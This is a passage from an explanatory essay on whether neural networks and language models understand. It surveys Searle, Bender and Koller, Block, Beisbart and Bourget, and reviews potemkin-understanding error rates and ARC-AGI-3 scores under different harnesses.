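This argument applies to neural networks too, because a person could do a network's arithmetic by hand. For the ImageNet network with 138 million weights, processing one photograph would take at least 138 million multiplications, or more than four years' work at one per second. The person would end up with the category number for "beagle" and might not know that the input was a photograph.

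The *systems reply* is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head. There would then be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand. But his head would now contain two sets of abilities, and his report in English that he doesn't understand Chinese would draw on only one of them. If someone asked him in Chinese what goes into soup, he would use the other to give a sensible answer that he couldn't translate.

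The *robot reply* is to give the program cameras and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle objected that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. He seems right about the person in the room, but he again assumes that the system can't understand anything the person doesn't.

Searle also pointed out that nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning is different, and that what language models do when they write out steps should count as one kind of reasoning, partly because some of people's fast, automatic thinking works similarly. Simulated addition does seem to be real addition. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like addition or more like a storm.

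Transfer scores can't settle whether a network understands, because Searle's Chinese room argument assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. Intervening on the network's internal representations can't settle it either. Suppose the instructions made Searle, inside the room, keep an Othello board on paper in a code he couldn't read. Changing the paper would change the moves he sent out, but he still wouldn't know he was playing a game.

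### Learning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a narrower argument in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020):

1. To understand a language, one has to connect its expressions with something outside language, such as objects or what speakers intend.
2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. So a system that learns from text alone can't learn what they mean.

Bender and Koller (2020) imagine a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages between the two people stranded there, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

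One reply is that text carries more of the world's structure than this suggests. Gurnee and Tegmark recovered approximate maps from models trained on text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for colour. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours.

This weakens the second premise but doesn't remove the problem. If you know only the distances between cities, you can draw the map in any orientation, or as a mirror image, and every distance will still be right. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes on the true coordinates of thousands of places, so they supplied the link between the model's internal map and the Earth. Text also contains many other relations, such as what lies north of what, and these leave fewer ways to match words to things. Bender and Koller can still object that "north"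 is another word that has to be matched to something in the world.

Another reply is to reject the demand for a link. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that using "justice" correctly requires only mastering its relations to words such as "fairness", "law" and "crime". This is plausible for "justice" but less so for "red". The linguist Mańczak, on whose work the paper draws, accepted that some words must be taken as given, since otherwise all definitions would be circular. The paper also calls it irrelevant whether such mastery is human-like understanding, so it sets aside Bender and Koller's question.

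Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained on form alone, so it doesn't apply to most of the networks in research on transfer, which didn't learn from text alone. A network trained on photographs learns from data that the photographed objects helped to cause, and one trained to match photographs with captions also learns to connect words with those data. Someone who shares Searle's view will call the pixels more symbols, but that is Searle's argument, and Bender and Koller's adds no support to it.

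### Right answers from a table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, although the programmers did all the thinking.

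The argument is that for any finite set of tests, some lookup table would give all the right answers without understanding anything, so right answers don't guarantee understanding. Testing a system on new tasks doesn't avoid this conclusion, because a programmer could have put those answers in the table too.

In practice, a network can't be a table of this kind. Even for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, a full table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, or about 10²³⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A network could store the answers to a few known test questions, but not to new ones that researchers choose after training.

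Learning from few examples is also evidence against a table, because a readout trained on separate entries would have nothing to carry over to new pictures. Researchers can also look inside a network, and the one that learned modular addition combined rotations instead of storing a list of sums. But anyone who replies this way accepts Block's main point, that whether a system understands depends on how it produces its answers. And many networks fall somewhere between a table and a single method, like the language models that add numbers with a collection of partial rules. Someone who wants to credit them with understanding has to say how fragmented a network's method can be before it no longer counts.

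### Reasons one can accept and use

Other critics concede that a network may know a great deal about what happens but deny that it grasps why. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, combines several accounts of what it takes to understand why something is so. The argument based on them is:

1. Understanding why something happened requires a correct explanation that one accepts, has good reason to accept, and can use to draw conclusions.
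2. A network that turns pictures into labels, or positions into later positions, doesn't accept or use any explanation.
3. So it doesn't understand why anything happens.

The premises fit a classifier well. A network can label an X-ray "pneumonia" without containing an explanation of what causes pneumonia, and transferring it to a new task doesn't add one.

Language models are a harder case. Beisbart lists the six abilities that Hills requires. The gardener whose tomatoes died in a frost must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give it in her own words. She must also be able to reason from the frost to the dead plants and back, and to do both for similar cases, such as a milder frost or plants that are only damaged. A language model can produce all six kinds of answer about tomatoes, so the second premise now depends on whether the model accepts the explanation it gives and whether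 that explanation affects its answers.

Models that write out reasoning before they answer don't settle the question, because the written steps may not produce the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that the interpretation is still unclear, even though an OpenAI reasoning model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

Researchers could test whether a model accepts its own explanation by changing that explanation. Suppose a model writes in its notes that frost killed the tomatoes and is then asked whether a greenhouse would have saved them. Researchers could change "frost" to "a fungus that thrives in warm, damp air" and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. If it did, and if the model also relied on the explanation in other tasks and gave it up when shown evidence against it, the model would at least treat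 the explanation as a person treats one she accepts. A critic who insists that real acceptance is a conscious commitment would need a separate argument about consciousness.

Whether a network understands is also a different question from whether people gain understanding by using it. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn about a phenomenon from a network whose workings they don't understand. The main limit, she says, is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares such networks to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins on a board move when fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own type. The board soon divides into separate areas, but this explained nothing about real cities until researchers had evidence that residents' preferences have such effects. The comparison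 is weaker than it looks, because people can state Schelling's rule but not the function that a large trained network computes. Beisbart adds that a network can give people an explanation only if it contains one, and that scientists typically don't know whether it does. Weyn and colleagues (2021), for instance, trained networks to forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, using hardly any knowledge of meteorology. A meteorologist who reads such a forecast learns that a storm is coming but not why. She may find out why by studying the network further, and none of this requires the network to understand storms.

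### Conscious grasp

People who see no colours at all may believe that ripe tomatoes are red because everyone tells them so. David Bourget, in "The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding" (2017), uses this case to distinguish believing something from grasping it. He argues that grasping it takes a conscious experience of the right kind. Applied to networks, the argument is:

1. Understanding requires grasping.
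2. Grasping requires conscious experience.
3. Good transfer doesn't show that a network has conscious experience.
4. So good transfer doesn't show that a network understands.

The conclusion is about the evidence. It leaves open that some network is conscious and does understand.

The main rival to the second premise is the view that grasping a claim means being able to draw the right conclusions from it. On that view, people who see no colours lack something because they can't tell by looking which of two tomatoes is ripe. A sleeping mathematician also seems to understand her proofs without experiencing anything about them. This example doesn't refute Bourget, because his defenders can answer that she could bring the proofs to mind when awake.

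If Bourget is right, whether a network understands depends on whether it is conscious, and theories of consciousness tie it to properties that transfer tests don't measure. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many different processes at once. A readout on frozen features shows only that the information is available to that readout. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. Two machines could then run the same weights and get the same scores while only one is conscious.

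Good transfer doesn't establish moral status either. Many philosophers think that a being matters for its own sake if it can suffer or enjoy things, and some would include beings that have desires but no feelings. When a network trained on photographs transfers well to X-rays, that isn't evidence that it has feelings or desires. Newborn babies would do badly on a transfer test, but nobody concludes from this that they can't suffer.

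### Potemkin understanding

A student who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if anyone who misunderstands the concept in one of these ways would get at least one question wrong. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly. A *potemkin*, named after villages that were only façades, occurs when a language model answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

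The argument is that anyone who understands a concept can apply it coherently, so a model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it doesn't understand it. To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when they had to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The paper reports the 28% as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means chance.

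Two further tests checked whether models are self-consistent. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. In the other, it wrote new questions, answered them, sometimes with a deliberate small mistake, and then graded the answers. The table converts the doubled figures to ordinary percentages. The last two models were trained to reason at length before answering.

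| Model | Misclassified examples after a correct definition | Disagreed about its own examples | Misgraded its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

The reasoning models rarely contradicted themselves about their own examples, but they were no better at grading their own answers. The grading test may partly measure something other than understanding, since a model can understand the concept and still fail by making a calculation error or by writing a correct answer when asked for a slightly wrong one.

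The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the researchers didn't give the tasks to people. Students sometimes memorise definitions that they can't apply, so the claim that no human would make these errors needs a measured human error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of errors that they think people wouldn't make. The post also criticises the paper's doubling of error rates, but its correction also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the paper hadn't doubled. The blogger still thinks that people would probably make fewer errors than the models did.

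A single definition may also be too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required some correct classifications, and found that this only modestly improved a model's chance of getting ten more questions right. Getting all ten right is a strict standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only about 35% of the time.

They conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but they examined only the models' answers. A model might have one good representation of rhyme that it uses when judging a poem but not when writing one. We would expect this if, as Beckmann and Queloz hold, different mechanisms handle different tasks. Either way, the errors give us good reason to think that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

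All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same test on newer ones. The closest evidence comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning. It reports that the OpenAI models rarely had trouble applying a definition supplied in the question, whereas the potemkin test measures whether a model can apply a definition it has produced itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes uneven performance in earlier reasoning models, whose accuracy still depended on how probable the correct output was as text.

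### Unfamiliar games

A system that uses familiar concepts incoherently might still be able to work out new rules and use them consistently. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures this with small games on a grid of coloured squares. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and at least two members of the public solved each one on their first attempt.

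The score on each level is the ratio of the human number of actions to the player's, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the easy first one is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that solved only the first level of every such game, in as many actions as the human baseline, would score about 7%. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%.

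| Month in 2026 | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore isn't progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model scored on the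 Standard harness.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies' models, because the harness treats them all alike. The adapter score seems fair for judging whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapter contains no hints about the games, unlike a specialised harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

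With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves. When researchers let it run code, it wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks very different from a model defining a rhyme scheme and then failing to rhyme. Nobody gave Astra a goal or labelled examples, which partly answers Boge's worry that someone else always has to connect a network's old features to a new task.

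The result doesn't show that potemkins have disappeared. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, while concepts such as analogy have unclear boundaries. A developer could also train a model on many similar games, and no one could tell from the score whether that had happened. Even so, the claim that such systems can't build and use a model of an unfamiliar world fitted the scores of March 2026 but doesn't fit those of September.

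### Which arguments evidence could answer

The argument from incoherence is the one that researchers could test most directly. They could give the potemkin tasks to current models and to people who can define the same concepts, and compare the error rates. If the models did as well as the people, the argument would fail for those concepts. Evidence also bears on Block's argument, because researchers can find out how a particular network produces its answers. They would still have to agree on which ways of producing answers count as understanding.

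Experiments can partly test the arguments about reasons and about text. They can show whether a model uses the explanation it gives, and whether adding pictures to its training changes how it uses words. They can't show that acceptance has to be conscious, or that a causal link through photographs is enough for meaning.

No experiment on transfer or representation could refute Searle's or Bourget's argument. Searle's is meant to hold however the room behaves and whatever records it keeps inside, and Bourget's says that understanding requires an experience, which neither kind of evidence detects. People who reject their conclusions have to dispute the premises, by arguing that a system can understand something that none of its parts understands, or that to grasp something is to be able to do certain things with it.
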